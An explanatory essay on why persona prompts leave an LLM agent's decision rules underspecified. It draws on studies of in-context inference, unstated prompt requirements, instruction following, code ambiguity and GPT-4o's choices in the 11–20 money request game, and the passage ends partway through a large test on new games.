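# Why persona prompts fail to fix an LLM agent's decision rules

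## What a persona prompt does and what it leaves open

A persona prompt is text in a language model's input that assigns the model a character, such as a cautious investor or a retired teacher in a small town. People write these prompts because they want the model to act as that character would in a simulated survey, an economic game or an online shop. Most persona prompts describe the character at some length but contain little about how the character makes decisions. The model still has to produce a decision, so the missing decision rules come mostly from its training.

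A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next one. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different answers. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. In post-training, they then adjust it to behave like the helpful assistant that chatbot users know.

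A chatbot's input usually begins with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in turn. Personas usually go in the system prompt, but some models have no separate place for one. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, is one of these, so the experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) placed the persona at the start of the user's message. Their baseline was the same task with no persona text. This baseline shows the model's default behaviour, which has to be measured before anyone can tell whether a persona changed a decision.

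In AI, "agent" commonly means software that takes observations from an environment and acts on that environment in a closed loop (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). An LLM agent is a language model used in this way, choosing actions as well as words in a task, game or simulation. The model writes each action as text, such as "buy kettle 2", and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) identifies this feedback, in which a model's outputs become the inputs of later calls, as what lets small effects build up over time.

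Persona text comes in three forms, illustrated here with an imaginary shopper. A role description is a line or two: "You are a careful buyer who values quality." A backstory is a longer account of the character's life, traits or past answers: "Marta is 46 and mends bicycles. Her first kettle leaked within a month, and she has read reviews before every purchase since." An exemplar is a sample decision or line of dialogue: "Offered a kettle of quality 8 at 40 euros and one of quality 5 at 25 euros, the buyer took the first."

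Real prompts look much the same. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) gives a simulated haggler a role description that begins "You are the seller who is trying to sell", followed by an item and a target price. The researchers deliberately left out any bargaining strategy. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) instead uses backstories for two software engineers and a research librarian. Each backstory includes a personal history, working preferences and some inner tensions, but no instructions about output format or quality. The rationale is that a bare label such as "you are a librarian" invites the model to react to the keyword, whereas it can respond to a whole person only by inferring how that person would behave.

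### Conditioning on a character

A persona prompt conditions the model's output, meaning that it changes which continuations of the text are likely. The agent's actions are part of the continuation, so a different prompt makes different actions probable. The prompt does not switch on a separate program for the character.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example from text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3 model. In a short story, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicts both will fall at the same rate. When it introduced Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicts the ball will land first. The description gave Pat's background but not Pat's view of falling bodies, and the model supplied a view that matched the background.

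Two early accounts explain this as inference about something hidden. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) took the hidden thing to be a task. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", although nobody stated the task. On their account, every training document has an underlying concept (a short biography runs from name to nationality to occupation), and a network that predicts documents well must learn to infer the concept from the opening lines. It does the same with a prompt. The probability of an output is then the average of its probabilities under each concept, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that this average settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided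 that rival concepts predict sufficiently different text. The proof covers artificial documents generated by simple statistical processes, and even on those, the networks they trained were sensitive to the order of the examples.

Andreas treats the hidden variable as the author of the text. He illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia that had three types of contributor. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling their authors, and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state halfway through an article could identify the author type with 98% accuracy. The network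 had therefore learned to track the type of author within each article, although it held no consistent set of beliefs across articles. Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals.

Shanahan and colleagues described much the same behaviour as role play. In their account, a chatbot's hidden prompt contains a short description of a character and some sample dialogue, and the most plausible continuation is whatever readers would expect from someone who fits both. But they thought the comparison to an actor was misleading in one respect, because the model never commits to a single character as an actor does by studying a part beforehand. It generates a distribution over characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

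Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and has the chatbot reveal the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers, because it never picked one. Similarly, a two-line persona prompt is consistent with a great many characters, and each fresh run can produce a different one.

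These are early statements, and Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about raw models before post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) restate the idea for current assistants. In their version, pre-training gives the model a large repertoire of characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. A persona prompt therefore has to pull the model away from a character that training has already made very likely. The three, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete this account is.

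The philosopher David Chalmers holds that Claude, Anthropic's model, "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, which reports and discusses this remark, argues that a model playing the Assistant is in a different position from one playing John F. Kennedy. An AI assistant would expect to encounter users, memory files and Python interpreters, but these make no sense for a president in the 1960s. If that is right, personas should be less stable in agents with tools than in chatbots. The essay offers no experimental evidence for its argument.

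The evidence on how exemplars work is better. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a prompt containing up to 128 yes/no answers that a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would give. They then tracked the probability that the next answer would match the persona. This probability changed little at first, then rose rapidly, then levelled off. A Bayesian model, in which exemplars add evidence to a starting level of belief, predicted the probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. The data also included runs in which they pushed the network's internal activations towards the persona. However, the result covers only answers to questions about what the character would say, and the Bayesian model includes only two hypotheses, the persona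 and everything else.

The Bayesian account does less well as a general theory of how models weigh evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested five open models, from Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-32B to Gemma-4-31B, on tasks where the correct belief can be computed after each observation. Without a reasoning phase, all five departed substantially from Bayes' rule after only a few observations. The newer ones often identified the most likely hypothesis but gave it too much or too little probability. Reasoning closed most of the gap with Bayes' rule for the three models that had it. A persona prompt may well push a model in the direction an ideal reader would go, but by the wrong amount.

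### One purchase, three rules

A persona prompt most often leaves open the decision rule, a mapping from situations to actions such as "cooperate unless the other player defected last round". "Values quality" is not a decision rule, because it does not specify how much money a given gain in quality is worth. The prompt is underspecified because it omits something that matters, so several incompatible behaviours satisfy it. Such omissions do measurable harm even in an application as ordinary as a trip adviser.

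The buyer from the samples above is a realistic case, because LLM agents have begun to buy things on people's behalf. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) tests whether a second language model can recover the persona from how such an agent behaves. The buyer's prompt contains a role description, "a careful buyer who values quality", and the exemplar in which the buyer took the kettle of quality 8 at 40 euros, written (8, 40), over the one of quality 5 at 25 euros, written (5, 25). At least three rules fit this prompt. "Top quality" takes the highest-quality kettle in the shop. "Quality floor" takes the cheapest kettle with a quality of at least 7. "Value for money" takes the kettle for which quality minus a tenth of the price is highest.

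Now the buyer enters another shop, which stocks (9, 80), (7, 30) and (6, 15).

| Rule | First shop | Second shop | Choice in the second shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quality | 8 is more than 5, so (8, 40) | 9 is the highest of 9, 7 and 6 | (9, 80) |
| Quality floor | only (8, 40) reaches 7 | (9, 80) and (7, 30) reach 7, and 30 is less than 80 | (7, 30) |
| Value for money | 8 − 4 = 4 against 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so (8, 40) | 9 − 8 = 1, 7 − 3 = 4, 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | (6, 15) |

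The rules lead to the same choice in the first shop and to three different choices in the second, and nothing in the prompt makes any of the three a mistake. A careful buyer who values quality could just as reasonably buy the 15-euro kettle as the 80-euro one.

Repeating the exemplar would not help either. All three rules predict the first purchase with certainty, so even a hundred records of it would not make any rule more likely relative to the others. This is a simple illustration of Xie and colleagues' distinguishability condition.

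### The choice as a mixture

The kettle case suggests a general way to write down what an agent with a persona does. Let *a* be the action, *p* the prompt, *s* the situation and *h* the history, meaning everything that has happened so far in the conversation or task. Then

$$P(a \mid p, s, h) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid p, s, h) \times P(a \mid s, r)$$

where the sum runs over decision rules *r*. The first factor is the weight on a rule, given the prompt, the situation and the history. The second is the probability of the action for someone who follows that rule in that situation. For the kettle rules it is always 1 or 0.

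The formula describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the model stores and consults a list of rules. Different sets of weights can even describe the same behaviour. For example, the rule "buy the most expensive kettle" would also lead to (9, 80), so no number of visits to the second shop could distinguish it from the top-quality rule. The formula also does not require the model to be a good Bayesian. Filbry and colleagues' findings concern how the weights change with evidence, and one can measure badly adjusted weights as easily as well-adjusted ones.

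The published work closest to the formula is *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), which splits an agent's behaviour into persona selection (which version of the character the model settles on for a task) and persona realization (how well it then carries that version out). Like the formula, the split is functional and does not assume separate modules inside the network. Zhang, You and colleagues proposed it to explain why one fixed prompt improved a model's scores on some tasks, made little difference on others and lowered them on several. The prompt described a professional who asks for missing information, admits limits, checks premises and responds to evidence. Keeping the prompt fixed does not fix the formula's weights, because they also depend on the situation.

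An agent can also choose the right rule but apply it badly, for instance by making a mistake in the subtraction that value for money requires. Their second component covers this kind of error.

Suppose the buyer's weights are 0.5 on top quality, 0.3 on quality floor and 0.2 on value for money. In the first shop every run buys (8, 40), so the persona looks stable. In the second shop, a hundred fresh runs of the same prompt would buy (9, 80) about 50 times, (7, 30) about 30 times and (6, 15) about 20 times. Two runs picked at random would agree only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Average spending would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 52 euros, though no kettle in the shop has that price. Small samples can mislead, since ten runs would split exactly 5, 3 and 2 only about one time in twelve.

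Adding a better exemplar, such as a record of the buyer taking (7, 30) in the second shop, would quickly change these weights. To allow for noise, we can assume that each rule leads to its own kettle 90% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the recorded choice under that rule, which gives 0.025, 0.27 and 0.01, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The weight on quality floor rises from 0.3 to about 0.89, though an actual model may move more or less than that. A user who knows the rule can also write it in the prompt: "Buy the cheapest kettle with a quality of at least 7."

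### Four ways for the weights to go wrong

Suppose the user intended the quality floor rule. With the weights above, only three runs in ten would do what the user wanted, because the weight is spread over several rules. If all the weight were on top quality, every run would buy the 80-euro kettle, so the agent would be consistent but wrong. Repeated runs can therefore show how much the agent's behaviour varies, but not whether it is following an unintended rule. Detecting that requires a situation where the intended rule and its rivals lead to different choices.

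The user may want some variation in an agent's choices. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, point out that the same person orders different dishes from the same menu on different days. They treat a person's recorded answer as one draw from a distribution, and aim to simulate the whole distribution. By that standard, an agent that always picks the most likely option simulates a variable person poorly. The purchase in the exemplar might also have been atypical for that person.

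In stereotype completion, the model draws the weights that the persona leaves open from traits or choices commonly associated with the named group, role or setting. Suppose adding "a pensioner" to "a careful buyer" shifts the runs towards the 15-euro kettle. The prompt still contains nothing about a budget, so the shift would come from a common association between pensioners and thrift. It is easy to miss because the result looks plausible, but an experimenter can expose it by changing only the group label.

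Some concrete wording does affect behaviour. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, the backstory of Ron, one of the engineers, includes a remark that his code tends to be short. The study treats this remark as a confound because it is so close to an instruction. Such a detail can produce a behavioural anchor, which is a way of behaving that sets a persona apart in the same direction in every task story and can usually be traced to concrete persona wording. In the formula, weight stays on one rule as the situation changes.

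Prompt sensitivity means that behaviour changes when the wording, format or order of a prompt changes but its intended meaning does not. If "values quality" gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "cares about quality" gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the preferred kettle changes from one that costs 80 euros to one that costs 15, even though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Filbry and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models for the probabilities of future events. Among other things, they checked whether a model is consistent across equivalent descriptions of an event. When each question went into a separate chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B broke this and other basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. With all the questions in one chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma failed in one scenario out of 30. When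 a persona prompt is used in many separate calls, the model likewise has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't keep new ones consistent with them.

A different problem arises within one long call, where the model can see its earlier answers and its decision weights can shift with that history. Researchers call it persona drift when the model moves away from its assigned character as a conversation or task goes on. A model's answers can shift even with no persona and no new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, with its previous answers in view. The average probabilities moved noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers put five answers from ordinary, separate runs in front of the sequence, most of that early movement disappeared.

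## A trip adviser's prompt with requirements left out

A travel company might write a chatbot prompt that covers the task, a friendly tone and a ban on handling bookings, but doesn't mention visas. The model may or may not remind a user planning a week in China to get a visa. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits, using three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining a piece of code, and writing a product description. Each prompt had a one-line task description followed by a list of requirements, and did not assign the model a persona.

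The researchers compiled 20 requirements for each task. Some came from prompts that developers had published, some from GPT-4o's suggestions about what might go wrong, and some from mistakes that smaller models had made. They kept requirements from the last two sources only if at least one of three annotators considered them important.

Each prompt listed ten of a task's 20 requirements. The first listed requirements 1 to 10, the second 2 to 11, and so on, returning to 1 after 20, so every requirement appeared in ten of the 20 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini answered 100 test requests per task with each prompt.

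Automatic checkers compared every answer with all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. Some checkers were short Python scripts, and the rest used GPT-4.1-mini with a written evaluation plan. A human annotator reviewed 1,095 judgements and agreed with 95.6% of them. This review matters because judge models can be far too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test with ten instructions per prompt in which a judge model rated 65.7% of answers fully compliant, while a program rated only 21.3% fully compliant.

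### What the models filled in

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases (44.7% for o3-mini), the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

Format requirements scored highest, at 70.7%, but only five of the 60 requirements concerned format, so the exact figure is unreliable. Models often open with a summary or avoid special characters without being told to, probably because of post-training. When requirements from developers' own prompts were left out, the models still reached the 98% mark on 65.2% of them. Developers seem to use much of their prompts to request things the model does by default.

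Models met requirements less consistently when the prompt left them out. Across the prompts that omitted a given requirement, the rate at which models met it had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for prompts that included it. These prompts differed only in which other requirements they contained, so whether a model gave safety guidelines for solo travellers, for example, varied a great deal with instructions about other matters. Some of the variation came from conflicting requirements, but when Yang and colleagues excluded those, the standard deviation was still more than 7 points for unstated requirements, compared with 0.8 for stated ones.

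Model updates caused similar problems in a comparison of three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. A developer who relied on the earlier behavior would have had no warning, since the prompt hadn't changed.

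### Requirements that depend on the situation

Models reached the 98% mark on only 22.9% of unstated conditional requirements, compared with 53.2% of unstated requirements that apply to every answer. Conditional requirements most resemble decision rules because they link a situation to an action. To follow "Mention visa rules if the trip crosses a border", a model must first recognize that the trip crosses a border, whereas it can satisfy "Be friendly" by habit because the same behaviour is right in every conversation.

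*Test, then Route* (2026) breaks such instructions into a test and two actions, one for each outcome. One of its examples is to flag an order if the total exceeds a limit and otherwise approve it. "Cooperate unless the other player defected last round" has the same structure, but "values quality" has no test or action.

The 22.9% figure may make the results look better than they were, because the checkers counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If only 40% of trips crossed a border, a chatbot that never mentioned visas would still score 60% on the visa requirement.

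The gap between conditional and other requirements may be partly an artefact of how the requirements were collected. Of the 24 conditional requirements, 21 came from GPT-4o's suggestions or from smaller models' mistakes, and a search for mistakes tends to find things that models do not do by default. However, conditional requirements were still significantly harder in an analysis of variance that included each requirement's source as a factor.

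Developers rarely write down conditional requirements. Only three of the 21 requirements from published prompts were conditional. A calculation by Yang and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests and the model violates it in half of those. The violation then appears in one answer in ten, and a developer has to read 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

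### Stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models meet each requirement less often, on average, when there are many. With a single requirement, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted. For example, it is hard to describe error handling while keeping the explanation accessible to someone with little coding knowledge. Other requirements were met less often without any obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples, where GPT-4o's rate dropped by 81.3 points.

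Yang and colleagues seem to go too far when they call stating every requirement an anti-pattern. When they repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, so a prompt that stated half of the requirements would satisfy roughly 72% overall. When the prompt stated 19 requirements, models still met 78.5% of them, so a requirement was more likely to be met in a long list than when the prompt left it out.

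Less detail sometimes helps. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which a less specific description of a programming problem turned a failing solution from Claude Sonnet 4 into a passing one. But it is hard to know in advance which details to drop.

Yang and colleagues instead choose prompts by measuring how well they work. They built two prompt optimizers, programs that try different prompts and keep the best one. Both score answers against all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt includes them. One optimizer includes or omits each requirement, using the scores so far to choose the next combination to try. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's average by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It was especially likely to drop format requirements. The other optimizer has a language model rewrite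 the whole prompt, and it gained 5.8 points, mostly by merging and reordering requirements. The 4.8% gain they report is the average of these two figures.

However, both optimizers gained less than one point on trip advice. The advantage of scoring each requirement separately is also uncertain, because a standard optimizer with only a general quality score scored just 0.2 points lower on the code task with the same dollar budget. The method also needs a list of requirements and a checker for each, which people who write personas seldom have.

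### Do newer models still struggle?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 are old models, and newer ones follow long lists of simple instructions much better. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 and found that current models included all 500 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, 2026). GPT-5.5 still included 99% when given 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize notes that including a word is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

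In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) mixed word rules with five others, such as an exact number of paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 75% of answers when there were 20 rules, in 24% when there were 40, and never when there were 80. If failures are independent and equally likely for each rule, the 75% figure means the model followed each rule nearly 99% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-4o, at 85% per requirement, would meet all 19 requirements in only about one answer in twenty. The improvement looks large, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of rules differ in difficulty.

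Models still fail with only a few constraints when those constraints are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested combinations of up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so a modest failure rate on each one soon adds up to a high chance of at least one failure.

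The finding therefore holds, but in a weaker form. The best models now have little trouble with twenty simple requirements, though they still struggle with a long list of demanding ones. There is less evidence on conditional instructions. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark of real agent prompts with various kinds of constraints, including "if..., then..." ones. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the prompts.

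Better instruction following does not remove the need to state requirements. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Omitting or obscuring one key detail of a request often made the report cover less of what the user needed. Removing the user's preferences usually had a smaller effect, often too small to distinguish from chance.

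### Ten programs that behave the same

A developer who suspects that a prompt leaves something open might run it several times and see whether the answers differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether this works for programming tasks. They used 378 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, in versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote ten programs for each description. The researchers treated two programs as equivalent if they produced the same outputs on all the test inputs.

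All ten programs behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. In 23% to 55% of tasks, the model produced the same incorrect behaviour every time, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions. Behaviour counted as incorrect if it differed from what the original problem intended, which the model often had no way of knowing.

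One problem is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Even its original description is ambiguous, since it could mean the largest number of any kind or the largest integer. The benchmark's tests expect the largest integer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind because its training strongly favours that reading. In the formula from the previous section, nearly all the weight is on a single rule because of the model's training rather than the prompt.

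Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning, since the flawed descriptions made Claude's programs 2.8 times as inconsistent on average. Agreement is much weaker evidence, partly because ten runs are so few. By Richter and Papadakis's formula, if ten programs match, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a run behaving differently is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 matching runs. Even then, the result would apply only to one prompt and one version of the model, and Yang and colleagues found that behaviour the prompt doesn't specify can change when either does.

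The models in both studies wrote advice, descriptions and code, and did not choose actions as a character. But the careful buyer's identical purchases may likewise come from the model's defaults and not from the prompt.

Having the model ask questions is only a partial remedy. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini question a simulated user whenever its programs disagreed. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct solutions from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% with the original descriptions, but it also raised the share of tasks with a consistent wrong answer from 23.0% to 48.7%. The model could ask only about differences between its own programs, so when they all shared a basic misreading, it asked about minor details and left the misreading uncorrected.

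## Personas and stated reasoning rules in the 11–20 money request game

Behavioural economists often want to know which decision rule led to a person's choice, but this is hard to tell because several rules can lead to the same choice. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which a player's choice gives a better clue to the rule. Researchers have since used it to test which prompts make a language model choose as people do.

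Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request. Each receives the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player ignores the other player and takes the obvious option, which here is 20, the largest guaranteed sum. A level-1 player expects to meet a level-0 player and asks for 19, which earns the bonus and pays 39 instead of 20. A level-2 player expects the other to ask for 19 and therefore asks for 18.

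| Level | Expected request of the other player | Own request | Payoff if the expectation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 19 + 20 = 39 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 + 20 = 37 |

A level-k player asks for 20 − k, down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20 and the sequence starts again. Players do not need to be certain what others will request. For instance, 18 is the best request for anyone who thinks that more than 52.5% of players will ask for 19.

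Standard game theory instead predicts that players will randomize. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by choosing differently, but if everyone asked for the same number, anyone could gain by asking for one less (or for 20 if that number were 11). Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for 19 must pay the same on average, which requires a 1 in 20 chance of the bonus, so 5% of players ask for 20. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% each for 16 and 15.

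Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. About three quarters of them asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so a player who has already gone below 20 loses no money by thinking a further step ahead. Students asked for 19 much more often in both variants than in the original game.

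| Share of requests (%) | 11–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, basic game | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students, basic game | 20 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Students, cycle version | 7 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Students, costless version | 16 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

### What one number reveals

A student's request alone is not enough to establish their level, because every number from 11 to 20 corresponds to some level by definition, even if the student picked it at random. Arad and Rubinstein therefore asked the students afterwards to explain their choices. Nearly all of those who chose 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Those who chose 11 to 16 often said they had guessed. Only one student described four steps of reasoning, and none described more. The statistical model that fitted best had levels 0 to 3 and a 32% rate of random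 choice.

How to interpret a request also depends on what players believe about each other. Someone who expects the other player to pick at random should ask for 19, just like someone who expects a 20. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players expect to meet a mixture of all lower levels. When Arad and Rubinstein fitted this model to their data, 17 was the best request for level 3 and every level above it.

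Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, formalize part of this as the condition that a game can reveal a player's level only if each level leads to a different action. Some games that researchers have used on language models fail this condition. In a simple version of one bargaining game, for example, a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player. The 11–20 game meets the condition for levels 0 to 9, but that doesn't make it possible to distinguish a level-1 player from a language model prompted to pick 19.

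### GPT-4o with and without a persona

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) looked for prompts that would make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer as a population of people would. They first ran the basic game 1,000 times with no persona. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of the runs, while 12% of the students did.

To compare two sets of answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

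$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of people who choose *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the share of model runs that do. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If people split evenly between two options, a model that splits 60 to 40 has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that splits 90 to 10 has about 0.51 (with natural logarithms). Most of the divergence comes from choices that people make often and the model makes rarely.

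Manning and Horton then tried four families of prompts. One family named 20 historical figures, including Cleopatra and Socrates. Another used the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which most psychologists consider unscientific. The third consisted of ten instructions of the form "You always pick N", one for each number from 11 to 20. The last contained ten prompts about strategic reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". For each family, an optimizer found the mixture of prompts whose combined answers came closest to the students' answers in the basic game. They then ran these mixtures on the two variants without adjusting the weights.

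| Prompts | Basic game | Costless version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than no persona | worse than no persona |
| Myers-Briggs types | 2.36 | worse than no persona | worse than no persona |
| "Always pick N" | 0 | worse than no persona | worse than no persona |
| Level-k mixture | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The historical figures and personality types barely improved on the default. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar and 10% Confucius, and the best mixture of personality types was entirely ENFP (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving). In the variants, these agents asked for 19. Caesar was a famous strategist, but his name doesn't indicate how many shekels to request, and GPT-4o seems to have fallen back on its default.

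The level-k mixture put 47% of its weight on the prompt about levels 1 to 3 and 34% on a similar prompt about levels 0 to 5. Most of the rest went to a prompt for picking low numbers at random and one for taking the safe 20. This resembles Arad and Rubinstein's conclusion about the students.

The comparison with the default agents is not quite fair, because the level-k agents were given more than a level. Unlike the default agents, they were also described in their prompts as human beings with cognitive biases, given an explanation of level-k thinking, and made to reason about the game in a separate step before answering. But Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had already found that GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, asked for 19 in every session, and in practically every session even when told to think step by step or to play as a human.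 The levels therefore probably account for most of the improvement, though running GPT-4o with the reasoning step and no levels would be a cleaner test.

### A perfect fit that did not carry over

The "always pick N" prompts fitted the basic game perfectly because the optimizer could match the share of agents picking each number to the share of students who had chosen it. When the payoffs changed, the students changed their choices, but these agents kept picking the same numbers. The divergence between the students' answers in the basic game and their answers in the costless version was 1.26, and for the cycle version it was 1.00, so even accurate data from the basic game predicted the variants poorly.

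Manning and Horton illustrate the problem with an imaginary dictator game, in which one player decides how to share a sum of money with another. Suppose people offer between $6 and $9 when they have $20 to share, and $1 or $2 when they have $5. The prompts "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" and "You are self-interested but fair" might both reproduce the offers in the $20 game, so those data alone give no reason to prefer either prompt. In the $5 game, the first prompt asks for offers larger than the whole sum, while an agent with the second could still offer a little less than half. A match in one setting cannot show which rule a prompt has induced, so the prompt also has to be tested in a setting where the candidate rules lead to different choices.

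By that standard, the cycle and costless versions are a weaker test of level-k reasoning than they appear. The best replies to 20, 19 and 18 are the same in all three versions, so a strict level-3 player always asks for 17. A fixed population of strict level-k players that matched the students in the basic game would therefore have failed on the variants exactly as the "always pick N" agents did. That leaves two explanations for the mixture's success. GPT-4o may have chosen lower levels when the payoffs changed, since the prompt didn't specify how often to use each level from 1 to 3. Or the mixture may have asked for 19 too often in the basic game, which happened to suit the variants better.

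Manning and Horton then tested the prompts on four new games, which 955 people played online. Three games used numbers from 1 to 10, and one used numbers from 1 to 7. They preregistered the prompts and the design. The level-k mixture reduced the divergence from people's answers by 53% to 73% compared with the default. In two of the games, it predicted the new participants' answers better than the original students' answers shifted down by ten. The "always pick N" agents still had instructions to pick numbers from 11 to 20, which these games do not allow.

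### 1,500 new games

The largest test drew on a family of 883,320 games. In each, two players choose numbers, and each player is paid according to their own number, with a possible bonus. The games differ in the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. For example, one game might give both players a bonus if their numbers differ by exactly 3, and another if the numbers add up to an even total. Some games reward undercutting and others reward cooperation, so knowing the answers to the original game helps little.

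Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each. After exclusions, they had 4,249 people and 1,490 games. They ran 100 level-k agents on each game, using the weights they had fitted to the Tel Aviv students months earlier. They then measured how much probability each method assigned to the choices people made.

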